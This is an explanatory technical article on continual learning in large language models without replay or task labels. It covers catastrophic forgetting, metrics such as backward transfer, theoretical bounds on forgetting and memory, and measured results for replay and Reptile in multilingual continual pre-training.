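# Continual learning without replay buffers or task identifiers in large language models

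## What counts as continual learning without replay or task labels?

Continual learning means training a model on data that arrives in sequence, with the aim that the model learns the new material and keeps what it learned before. It is expensive for large language models. A developer trains such a model once on a very large body of text and later wants to add last month's events, a new programming language, or the vocabulary of a law firm. Training on the new text alone tends to damage the model's existing abilities. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

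The usual remedies are replay and task identifiers. Replay mixes examples from earlier stages of training into later ones, and a replay buffer stores those examples. A task identifier labels an example with the task it belongs to, so that a trainer can, for instance, give each task its own part of the model. Training without either is harder, and the reasons for trying are mostly practical.

Old data is sometimes unavailable. Privacy rules may forbid a hospital or a bank to keep it, a concern that Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise in *Beyond Static Models* about any method that retains raw samples. Anyone who starts from a released model usually lacks the original training text because the developer has not published it, as Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*. Labels can be missing too, because web pages and user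 conversations do not arrive sorted by task. Storage is a weak reason to avoid replay when the data is text, since a billion words of English fit in several gigabytes, though Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018) cite it alongside privacy in *Task-Free Continual Learning*. Compute probably matters more. Every old example in a fixed training budget displaces a new one, so Korte and colleagues treat compute, not buffer size, as the binding limit when a model continues training on large corpora.

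### Weights, gradient steps and adapters

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that scale the signals passing through the network. A large model has billions of them. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, and the same weights serve many subjects, so there is no separate set for Python that a trainer could freeze while training the model on French.

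Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. In a gradient step, the training program takes a small batch of text, works out for each weight how the loss on that batch would change if the weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, with $\eta$ the learning rate. Only the batch enters the calculation. If the batch is all Python, nothing in the step registers what the same move does to the model's French.

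Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, measured on text held back from training. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the best possible score, while one that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20.

Developers apply this procedure in stages. Pre-training uses raw text. Fine-tuning uses prompts paired with answers, and the loss is computed on the answer given the prompt. Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a $W$ of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072, or less than one per cent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which is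 a large part of its appeal to people who worry about forgetting.

### Catastrophic forgetting and its opposite

In the classic demonstration, from 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on seventeen addition facts involving the number one until it had them all right, and then on the facts involving two. After a single round of the twos, the network no longer answered the ones properly. Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in models of recognition memory the following year. Researchers had expected milder forgetting. Geoffrey Hinton and others conjectured in 1986 that the many small weight changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recall in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, but the changes do not cancel out this way. The network is large enough to learn both sets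 of facts, since it does so when the trainer interleaves them.

The opposite failure is a model that retains everything it has learned but learns nothing new. Plasticity is a model's capacity to learn new material, stability is its capacity to retain the old, and measures that increase one often reduce the other. Freezing all the weights gives perfect stability and no plasticity. Ordinary training strongly favors plasticity over stability, but does not guarantee plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that networks trained on 2,000 successive tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of photograph, learned the late tasks no better than a linear network.

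### Identifiers and boundaries

A phase is one stage of a training sequence, usually devoted to one domain or task. In 2018, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias proposed three scenarios for continual learning, which differ in whether the model is given a task identifier at test time and, if not, whether it must infer the task. The standard illustration is Split MNIST, which divides images of handwritten digits into five phases of two digits each. In the task-incremental scenario, the network gets a task identifier with each test image, so for an image from the second phase it only has to decide between, say, a 2 and a 3. In the domain-incremental scenario, it gets no identifier and does not strictly need one, because in every phase it decides whether the digit is even or odd. In the class-incremental scenario, it must choose among all ten digits without an identifier, so it must in effect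 work out which phase the image belongs to.

The difference is large. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) ran the same methods through all three scenarios in *Three types of incremental learning*. One method was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier phases.

| Final accuracy on Split MNIST | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
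|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| All data at once | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

EWC looks like a solution only when the task identifier is available at test time. Without it, EWC is barely better than doing nothing, while replay performs far better. Task identifiers were available during training in every run, so the table shows only the effect of having them at test time.

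A language model trained on prose, then Python, then mathematics is closest to the domain-incremental case, because it always predicts the next token from the same vocabulary and users do not label their prompts. But text often reveals its domain, so the model can infer much of what a label would have provided. The missing label matters more when two tasks look alike, as with the refund policies of two different shops.

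A task identifier lets the trainer send each training example to the right component, such as one adapter among several. If the identifier is also available at inference, the model can use it to pick the same component when a prompt comes in. A known task boundary, the moment when one phase ends and the next begins, gives less information because it shows that the data has changed but not what it has changed to. Many methods still need it. At each boundary, EWC calculates which weights matter, and Learning without Forgetting, as Korte and colleagues note, takes its snapshot of the old model. If no task ever comes back, a trainer who knows the boundaries can count them to recover the identifiers for training, but the count doesn't help identify the task at inference.

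Strictly, "task-free" learning uses neither task identifiers nor known task boundaries, but papers use the term inconsistently. *LargeMonitor* (2026) defines the setting by the absence of task identities in training and testing. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) starts from the absence of boundaries and infers that identifiers are also absent. The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues describes task-free streams as ones in which tasks may gradually blend into each other and recur, and it lists four meanings of the related term "task agnostic".

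A method may also detect task boundaries itself. Aljundi and colleagues took a plateau in the training loss as a sign that the network had settled, and updated their importance scores at that point. For language models, *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) infers from each batch whether it resembles an earlier task. Such methods are task-free in the strict sense because they get task information from the data, although someone still has to choose the criterion for a change. They can still use replay, as Aljundi and colleagues did with a buffer of up to 100 difficult examples.

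### A few thousand examples or a billion tokens

Continual fine-tuning is sequential training on prompts with answers, while continual pre-training is further next-token training on raw text. *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* (2024) treats them as related but separate lines of research. The most obvious difference is the amount of data. In *TFGN*, a paper on an architecture for continual pre-training, Ganguli (2026) contrasts the 1,000 to 5,000 samples per task in much of the earlier work with training phases of a billion tokens or more. At 200 tokens per sample, 5,000 samples contain a million tokens, a thousandth of a billion-token phase.

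So a method that works in fine-tuning may not work with much more data. A constraint that keeps the old weights roughly in place over a million tokens may fail to do so over a billion, or may restrict them so much that the model cannot learn the new material. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how data, compute and team size all shrink from general pre-training through domain training to fine-tuning, so the people who most need to adapt a model often don't have its original data.

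### What a method may keep

A method without a replay buffer can still retain a lot of information from earlier training. On a strict reading, "no replay" means that the model is not trained again on old examples or imitations of them.

| Kept from earlier phases | What later training does with it | Label or boundary it usually needs | Admitted by a strict "no replay"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | Penalises movement of weights with high scores | Boundary | Yes |
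| Stored gradient directions | Removes the part of each new step that would disturb old tasks | Boundary | Yes, if only the directions remain |
| Frozen copy of the model | Penalises outputs that drift from those of the copy | Boundary | Yes, if the comparison uses only new text |
| One adapter per task | Trains the current adapter and leaves the others alone | Identifier in training and in use | Yes, but it is not task-free |
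| Text generated by the model | Mixes it into the new data | Often a boundary | No |

Importance scores enter the loss as a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 .$$

Here $\Omega_i$ is the score of weight $i$, $\theta_i^*$ is its value when the trainer last computed the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method must store two extra numbers for every weight. Chen and colleagues rate the storage needs of this family as low and those of replay as high, but for a language model, replay can need less storage. A model with eight billion weights needs 16 billion extra numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 32 gigabytes, several times the size of a billion tokens of plain text. Scores for the weights of a small adapter would take far less space.

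Whether a method that uses gradient directions counts as replay-free depends on where those directions come from. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduces a method that checks each new step against the gradients of earlier tasks and corrects any step that would raise the loss on those tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues, in the 2024 chapter, classify it as optimisation rather than replay, which is a fair description of the mechanism. But it doesn't qualify here, because it needs a buffer of stored examples to recompute the earlier tasks' gradients.

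Methods that compare the model with a frozen copy of its earlier self need text to run both on. Learning without Forgetting uses the new data, so it stores no old inputs. But if a model moves from prose to Python, the comparison shows only how the old model handled Python, while the ability at risk is prose. Training a separate adapter for each task avoids interference by construction. Shi and colleagues note that this can bring forgetting to zero when the task identifier is available in use or the system infers it correctly. Without an identifier, the method therefore depends on choosing the right adapter.

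Whether rehearsal on model-generated text counts as replay-free is contested. It needs no stored data and works when the original data is lost, so someone with only those problems might well accept it. But it still rehearses old material, and it doesn't remove the privacy concern, because a model can reproduce passages from its training text. Some authors use a much narrower definition. Ganguli also rules out importance penalties, gradient projection and any operation triggered by a task boundary, which are restrictions on the mechanism that go well beyond excluding replay.

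### Backward transfer

The standard measure of forgetting is backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier phases after later ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined it for accuracy. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the test accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, with $T$ tasks in all. Then

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

Each term compares accuracy at the very end with accuracy just after the model learned that task. Negative values mean forgetting. For perplexity, where higher is worse and where a rise of two points means more at 5 than at 50, Ganguli uses a relative change with the sign reversed. If $M_{t,d}$ is the perplexity on domain $d$ after phase $t$, and $\tau(d)$ is the phase that trained on $d$, then

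$$\text{bwt}_d = -\,\frac{M_{T,d} - M_{\tau(d),d}}{M_{\tau(d),d}},$$

and backward transfer is the average over domains. A value of −1 means that perplexity has doubled. The accuracy version counts in fractions of test questions, so the two scales do not compare.

Two hypothetical models train on prose, then Python, then mathematics. Model A learns in the ordinary way. Model B's trainer freezes all its weights after the prose phase.

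| Perplexity | A: prose | A: Python | A: maths | B: prose | B: Python | B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After phase 1 (prose) | 20 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| After phase 2 (Python) | 26 | 5 | 24 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| After phase 3 (maths) | 25 | 5.5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 |

Model A's perplexity on prose rose from 20 to 25, which gives −(25 − 20)/20 = −0.25. Its perplexity on Python rose from 5 to 5.5, which gives −0.10. Its backward transfer is the average over these two earlier phases, −0.175. For model B both terms are zero, so its backward transfer is 0. That is better than model A's score, even though model B has learned nothing since the first phase and its perplexity on Python is more than five times model A's.

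This scoring favors slow learners in the same way as frozen ones. A model that reaches a perplexity of 20 on Python and never improves scores 0 on Python, while one that reaches 5 and slips back to 10 scores −1, although its final perplexity is half as high. Something similar happened when Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each of twenty rotated-digit tasks its own small network and trained with one pass through the data. Backward transfer was 0.00 because the networks shared nothing, but average accuracy was only 0.56, against 0.83 for one network trained on all the data shuffled together.

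Average accuracy does not fix this by itself. The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues gives the example of a rigid model that scores 100% on the first task and 0% on the second, and a plastic model that does the reverse, so their averages are equal. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest preferring the model with the higher transfer scores when averages are similar, but on backward transfer that would favour the rigid model. A reader also needs to know how well the model did on each phase just after training on it, compared with an unprotected model trained on the same data.

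The score also depends on how the changes are averaged. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malware detection, averages over every later phase, not just the last. For model A, that rule includes the −0.30 for prose after phase 2 and gives −0.22. Counting the final domain, whose own change is always zero, would give −0.12. None of these figures covers what a released model knew before the first phase, so researchers test general abilities separately. Perplexity can also understate the damage. Ganguli describes a model that, after a Python phase, continued English prose with Python code. This failure, known as domain collapse, cannot be identified from an average over tokens.

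Korte and colleagues stress that even a task-free method needs task boundaries for its evaluation, because forgetting is a difference between phases and someone has to decide where each phase ends. If an evaluator treats model A's first two phases as a single phase of prose and Python, the reference value for prose changes from 20 to 26 and its score from −0.25 to +0.04, even though the model and its training are the same.

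## Why does new training damage old knowledge, and must it?

A model with two weights can show how the damage happens. The model multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. Task A has one example, the input (1, 0) with the target 1, and the weights (1, 0) fit it exactly. Task B also has one example, the input (0.6, 0.8) with the target 0. With those weights, the model outputs 0.6 for Task B's input, so training has to lower the output by 0.6.

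A gradient step on B moves the weights along B's input, since that is the direction in which B's answer changes fastest. Training until B fits gives

$$(1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48).$$

B's answer is now 0, but A's has fallen from 1 to 0.64, an error of 0.36. That error is the size of the correction, 0.6, times the overlap (inner product) between the two inputs, which is also 0.6 here. A lower learning rate would not help, because shorter steps follow the same line to the same end point.

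The damage was avoidable, because the weights (1, −0.75) give 1 for A and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for B. The trainer can reach them by keeping every update perpendicular to A's input, which here means leaving the first weight alone and lowering the second. But B's data contains no information about A's input, so the trainer must have stored that input's direction. Much of the theory of forgetting concerns how much a learner has to store, and what happens if it stores only its current weights.

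### Gradient interference in a network

In a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of the input. A small step on example B, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on example A by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_A \approx -\eta\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_A \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_B .$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the step also lowers A's loss. If they oppose each other, the step raises A's loss, which researchers call gradient interference. In the two-weight model, A starts with a perfect fit and a gradient of zero, so the conflict appears only once the weights have begun to move. A language model's loss on old text, by contrast, is never zero. Interference can occur even in large models. Two random directions in a space of billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, but the gradients of two texts in a shared network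 are not random directions.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) looked for this effect in Qwen and Llama models with one to seven billion parameters. It ranked the benchmark questions whose gradients conflicted with the new training by the strength of the conflict. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 137 questions in the third with the strongest conflict and 4 in the third with the weakest. On medical questions the gap was smaller, 113 against 37. Fragile answers may explain part of the pattern, since a question the model barely gets right can have a large gradient and is also easy to forget.

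Training on new text can cause forgetting even when the text doesn't conflict with what the model already knows. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, called an output embedding, that sets how strongly each internal state favors that token. Every training step raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others, so a token that never occurs in the new text only has its score lowered. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting in models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters to these rows. In the seven of their eight settings that trained stably, a one-line change to the optimizer removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without impairing learning of the new material. Repairing the rows after training recovered less than 5%. The effect depends on how much of the vocabulary the new text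 leaves out, so it should matter more for a move from English to Korean than for one from news to fiction.

### Task similarity and task order

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, extended the two-weight case to any number of weights and tasks. They assume that each task leaves some freedom, so that many settings of the weights fit it, and that at least one setting of bounded length fits all the tasks together. This second assumption is called joint realizability. The trainer runs plain gradient descent on each task until the fit is perfect, with no protection for earlier tasks. Learning a task then moves the weights to the nearest point that fits it:

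$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*),$$

where $w^*$ is a solution shared by all tasks and $P_t$ is a projection, which removes the part of the gap that task $t$'s data can detect.

A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so training never moves the weights farther from the shared solution. In the two-weight model, training on B reduces their distance from (1, −0.75) from 0.75 to 0.45, even though it raises A's error from 0 to 0.36. If training then continues to alternate between A and B, A's error is 0.13 after the second round and 0.05 after the third. Returning to A is replay if the trainer arranges it, but some domains recur on their own, as weekday and weekend traffic do, and then the model gets the same benefit without replay.

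With two tasks seen once each, the effect of similarity depends on the angle $\theta$ between their inputs. The worst average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos^2\theta\,(1-\cos^2\theta),$$

which is zero at 0° and at 90° and peaks at 1/8 when the angle is 45°. Perpendicular tasks do not touch each other, and tasks with the same directions share everything, so the harm lies in between. When tasks have many examples, several angles describe the relation between them, and Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting is zero for every possible set of targets exactly when each of these angles is 0° or 90°. If the two tasks keep alternating, the peak moves toward small angles, because nearly identical tasks correct each other very slowly.

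"Similar" has a narrow meaning here, because the formula holds the length of the shared solution fixed. In the two-weight model with targets of 1 and 0, as the inputs get closer together, the weight vector that fits both must get longer, and A's error after training on B approaches 1. Forgetting is therefore severe for two nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, even though they are similar in the ordinary sense.

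Evron and colleagues construct worst-case sequences in which a model that sees each task once forgets almost everything it learned. The forgetting gets closer to total as the number of tasks grows. Consecutive tasks in these sequences are similar, so the weights barely move toward the solution they share, while the last task conflicts as much as possible with most of the earlier ones. A stream that drifts slowly from one domain to a distant one could have roughly this structure, which is discouraging for task-free learning.

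Such sequences are special, however. If the tasks repeat in a cycle or come in random order, the worst-case forgetting falls toward zero as training continues. The 2022 bound for random order is $9(d-r)/k$ after $k$ tasks, where $d$ is the number of weights and $r$ is the average number of independent directions in a task. For a language model with billions of weights, where each task covers a small part of them, this bound is uninformative until the number of tasks is also in the billions.

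Later work removed the dependence on model size. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves an error bound of $7/\sqrt[4]{k-1}$ after $k$ tasks in random order, even if no task repeats, with the scales of the data and the solution both set to 1. After about 10,000 tasks, the bound is still 0.7. In *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) lowered the bound to $5\ln k/k$, or about 0.005 after 10,000 tasks, by penalizing movement away from the previous task's final weights. The penalty treats all weights alike, so it needs no importance scores. Limiting the number of gradient steps per task has the same effect. If the penalty grows on a suitable schedule, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, which they prove is the best any method can do in the worst case.

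A frozen model could not achieve this, because the error is an average over all tasks, including those still to come. The method keeps no old data, but it needs task boundaries, and the version with a fixed penalty also needs the number of tasks in advance. Its biggest limitation is that it relies on tasks arriving in random order. A trainer without access to old data can't shuffle the stream, and a bad order can keep the loss high. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) contains a sequence whose average loss stays near 1/8 however long it gets.

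*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) studies data that arrives in a stream and finds that placing similar tasks close together reduces forgetting. In its experiments, a model forgot more of the first task the later a similar task appeared in the sequence. Forgetting also rose steadily as the last task shared fewer classes with the first, with no peak at intermediate overlap. That seems to contradict the formula above.

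Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, offer a likely explanation, which is that the pattern depends on spare capacity. They make a second task by randomly rotating the inputs of the first within a fraction $\alpha$ of the dimensions, so a larger $\alpha$ means less similar tasks. A shared solution of the kind Evron and colleagues assume exists with high probability when each task's data occupies at most half of the dimensions. Their exact formula for the expected forgetting, taking the worst possible first task, gives these values for a large number of weights:

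| Share of dimensions that the first task occupies | Similar tasks ($\alpha$ = 0.1) | Intermediate ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | Unrelated ($\alpha$ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.061 | 0.119 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.061 | 0.010 |

When a model has few spare weights, forgetting always increases as the tasks become less similar. Forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity only when the model has far more weights than the task needs. Goldfarb and colleagues found the same interaction in a small neural network trained on images with shuffled pixels. The two papers measure similarity differently, so this doesn't fully settle the disagreement.

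The middle column matters more for large models. As the occupied share approaches zero, forgetting becomes $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$, which is 0.0625 for tasks of intermediate similarity and does not shrink further. Spare capacity ensures that a good joint solution exists, but ordinary training on the second task may not find it.

### How much must a learner remember?

*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) defines a learner that never forgets. This learner keeps every weight setting that fits all the tasks so far and searches only those settings for a solution to the next task. If there is a setting that fits every task, the learner never loses it. The paper also argues that the learner can't keep fewer settings, because any setting it discards might be the only one that fits a later task.

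For linear regression, the set can be described compactly by the current weights and a list of the directions in which they can still move without affecting any earlier task. The list gets shorter as tasks accumulate. The perpendicular update in the two-weight model is the simplest example of a move in such a direction, and Peng and colleagues show that updates of this kind reach a joint solution. Memory is the obstacle in a large model. A single direction for eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a thousand directions take 16 terabytes. Projection methods for real networks therefore work layer by layer and use approximations.

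The ideal learner also cannot replace an answer that has become outdated. If task B has the same input as task A but a different target, no parameter setting fits both, and the learner keeps the old answer. A model protected this way could not update the name of a prime minister after an election, because the protection blocks parameter changes in the direction the correction requires.

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) analyze the problem without assuming a linear model or a shared solution. They call a learner optimal if, after every task in every permitted sequence, its weights meet a fixed standard on all tasks so far, such as an error below some threshold. The learner may carry any additional information forward. It has to find weights that lie in every task's solution set, meaning the set of weights that meet the standard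 on that task. This is at least as hard as deciding whether any such weights exist. They conclude that the problem is NP-hard if the solution sets can be arbitrary polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

Their example is a linear model that must stay within a fixed error on every training example. Each example contributes two linear inequalities, and together these bound a polytope. This case does not seem computationally hard, since a learner that had kept all the inequalities could find a common solution in polynomial time by linear programming. But keeping them amounts to keeping the old examples, so the difficulty there is memory. Peng and colleagues avoid the hardness result by assuming that a shared solution exists, so their learner does not have to decide whether there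 is one.

The other half of the title, perfect memory, means that the learner must be able to reconstruct at least one representative of every group of equivalent solutions that the earlier tasks have left open. Knoblauch and colleagues think this is why replay tends to do better than penalties on weight changes. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't require stored examples. In linear regression, the list of free directions is enough. The result also assumes that almost any task can come next, and a narrower range of tasks could require much less memory.

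Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, put a number on the memory. Their learner sees $k$ tasks once each, can draw as many examples as it likes from the current one, and must end with an error of at most $\epsilon$ on all of them. A single rule that answers everything correctly exists. They prove that for some families of rules the learner needs memory in the order of

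$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\epsilon}\ \text{bits},$$

where $b$ is the number of bits in one input and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the family of rules is. Learning a single task takes about $d/\epsilon$ examples, so this is roughly the size of a replay buffer that holds a full training set for every task. The correct rule itself would fit in about $db$ bits. The learner needs the rest because it doesn't know in time which details will matter.

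A simplified version of their proof shows why. In the first $k$ tasks, the correct answer to every example is yes, so a learner could always answer yes and be right. In the final task, the learner finds out that the answer in one earlier region of inputs is no, except at the few points it saw there. It could not have known which region this would be, so it must have stored the points from all of them. However, if the learner can go through the whole sequence several times, it needs little more memory than for one task, and the number of passes required grows only with the logarithm of $k/\epsilon$.

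### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Keeping the old knowledge is not enough if the model must also work out which task an input belongs to. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, studied the class-incremental scenario. They write the probability that an input belongs to a class as a product:

$$P(\text{class}) = P(\text{class} \mid \text{task}) \times P(\text{task}).$$

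If the model gives the right class a probability of 0.95 within its task, but gives the right task a probability of only 0.60, the final probability of the right class is 0.57. Because the two probabilities multiply, their log losses add. This fits the results on Split MNIST, where elastic weight consolidation did well only when the model had the task identifier at test time.

Predicting the task is closely tied to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognizing that an input is unlike anything in a given task. Kim and colleagues prove that good predictions within each task and a good detector for each task are together necessary and sufficient for a good class-incremental model. The detectors can be implicit in the model's outputs. Small errors accumulate across detectors. If each has a loss of 0.01, the proven bound on the loss from predicting the task is about 0.10 for ten tasks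 and 1.0 for a hundred. Without replay, the first task's detector also never trains alongside examples from the second task. A follow-up, *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023), proves that class-incremental learning is possible in principle under assumptions that include the learnability of out-of-distribution detection.

The theorem applies to a finished model and does not rule out any way of training it. It also assumes that every input belongs to exactly one task. Language often violates this assumption harmlessly, because a sentence about Python can belong to both prose and programming, and the next word may be the same in either. The requirement matters when the right answer depends on the task, as with the two shops' refund policies. A model can in principle tell those cases apart if the prompt names the shop, but no training method can supply that information if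 the prompt leaves it out.

*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) connects this question to the memory bounds by arguing that forgetting is inevitable for learners that pass only their weights from task to task. It also argues that a hypernetwork, which generates another network's weights from a context signal, can escape this limit. Without task identifiers, however, the hypernetwork has to get its context from the input, which brings back the difficulty of recognizing the task.

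### Room for new knowledge in a large pretrained model

The hardness and memory results describe the worst case over artificial tasks, where each new task can be chosen to expose whatever the model failed to store. When a model moves from general text to legal text, the new domain isn't chosen that way. The two domains share grammar, vocabulary and many facts, and pre-training has already produced features that are useful for both. Even if the memory requirement grows with the number of tasks, a model could still learn many of them if it starts with enough unused capacity.

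Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per parameter, or two to four gigabytes for eight billion parameters. To see what happens as this capacity runs out, they trained small models mainly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the models had generated. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model with six million parameters, pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, at every setting of the penalty.

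This supports the view that forgetting becomes unavoidable only near saturation, but the evidence is limited. Most of the models had at most 46 million parameters, and most experiments added a single new task. A large parameter count also doesn't guarantee spare capacity. Marek and colleagues note that developers who want small, cheap models train them on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, far beyond the 7 to 20 that make the best use of training compute.

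Optimization may also explain why longer pre-training leads to more forgetting. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) mentions limited capacity as a possible cause but investigates how the learning rate in fine-tuning determines how far the weights move away from regions that preserve the pre-trained features. A better training recipe might fix forgetting caused by the weights moving too far, whereas a model that lacks capacity needs more parameters.

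Marek and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate in fine-tuning reduces forgetting up to a point, beyond which it only makes training longer. In the two-weight model, lowering the rate would have made no difference. The linear theory therefore leaves out something that happens in real networks, most likely that their internal features change during training, whereas the inputs of a linear model stay fixed. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) similarly criticizes the simplified models for predicting which combinations of tasks cause forgetting without explaining what happens to the representations. The linear results apply most directly to very wide networks whose features barely change during training, and it is unclear how closely a language model trained on a billion tokens of new text resembles such a network.

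Even when a model has spare capacity, the optimizer needs some signal of what to preserve. The penalty in the Spanish experiment provided one, but it relied on self-generated text, which a strict ban on replay excludes. Marek and colleagues removed the penalty in a similar experiment with mathematical text. Larger models still forgot less than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss, though size reduced forgetting much less than the penalty had.

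## How much do large models forget when nothing protects them?

Theory does not settle how much a large model forgets in practice, so a replay-free method needs a measured baseline that shows how much ordinary training makes a model forget and how much of that loss replay would prevent. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) provides one at the scale of real pre-training. Its four models use the architecture of Meta's Llama family and have 99 million, 560 million, 1.1 billion and 5.7 billion parameters. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of English web text, then 100 billion of French, then 100 billion of German.

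In some runs, 25% or 50% of every batch came from text the model had already seen. The number of new tokens stayed the same, so a replay rate of 25% raised the compute per new token by a third, and a rate of 50% doubled it.

Other runs used Reptile, a procedure that encourages gradient alignment. The trainer saves the weights, trains for 500 batches, and then keeps only a tenth of the resulting change:

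$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_{\text{saved}} + 0.1\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{saved}}).$$

Over many rounds, Reptile favors weights at which the gradients of different batches point the same way instead of interfering. It adds almost no compute and needs neither old data nor task boundaries, so on its own it is task-free in the strict sense. But without replay, nearly all the batches between two saves of the weights come from one language, so Reptile can align the gradients of French batches with each other but does little to align them with the gradients of English batches.

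| Loss on English | Compute per new token | 1.1B: after English | 1.1B: after German | 5.7B: after English | 5.7B: after German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1× | 3.00 | 3.70 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Reptile only | about 1× | 2.80 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 25% replay | 1.33× | 2.50 | 2.78 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 50% replay | 2× | 2.30 | 2.50 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| 25% replay and Reptile | 1.33× | 2.55 | 2.62 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
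| 50% replay and Reptile | 2× | 2.20 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

The unprotected 1.1-billion-parameter model forgot a great deal. Its English loss rose from 3.00 to 3.70, doubling its perplexity from 20 to 40. Across English and French, its backward transfer on the relative perplexity scale was −0.62, compared with −0.25 for 25% replay and −0.14 for 50%.

In the largest model, by contrast, English loss rose by only 0.10, both without replay and with 25% replay. Backward transfer was −0.16 without replay, −0.13 with 25% replay and −0.17 with 50% replay, so replay made almost no difference on this measure. Yet replay looks indispensable when judged by final loss averaged over the three languages, which was 1.47 without replay and 1.08 with 25% replay.

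Most of that gap existed before the model saw any French. At the end of the English phase, the unprotected model had a loss of 1.90 and the model with 25% replay had a loss of 1.20. English was the first language, so replay could only repeat English text. A third more training does not normally lower the loss by 0.70, so the runs probably differed in some other way too. The gap in final losses therefore overstates how much replay preserved at this size.

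The same doubt applies to the benchmark scores. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the unprotected 5.7-billion-parameter model scored 55.3%, against 66.7% with 25% replay and 67.8% for a model trained on all three languages together. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the three scored within a point of each other. Adding Reptile to 25% replay raised the average over three English benchmarks to 76.8%, slightly above the 76.0% average of joint training's three scores.

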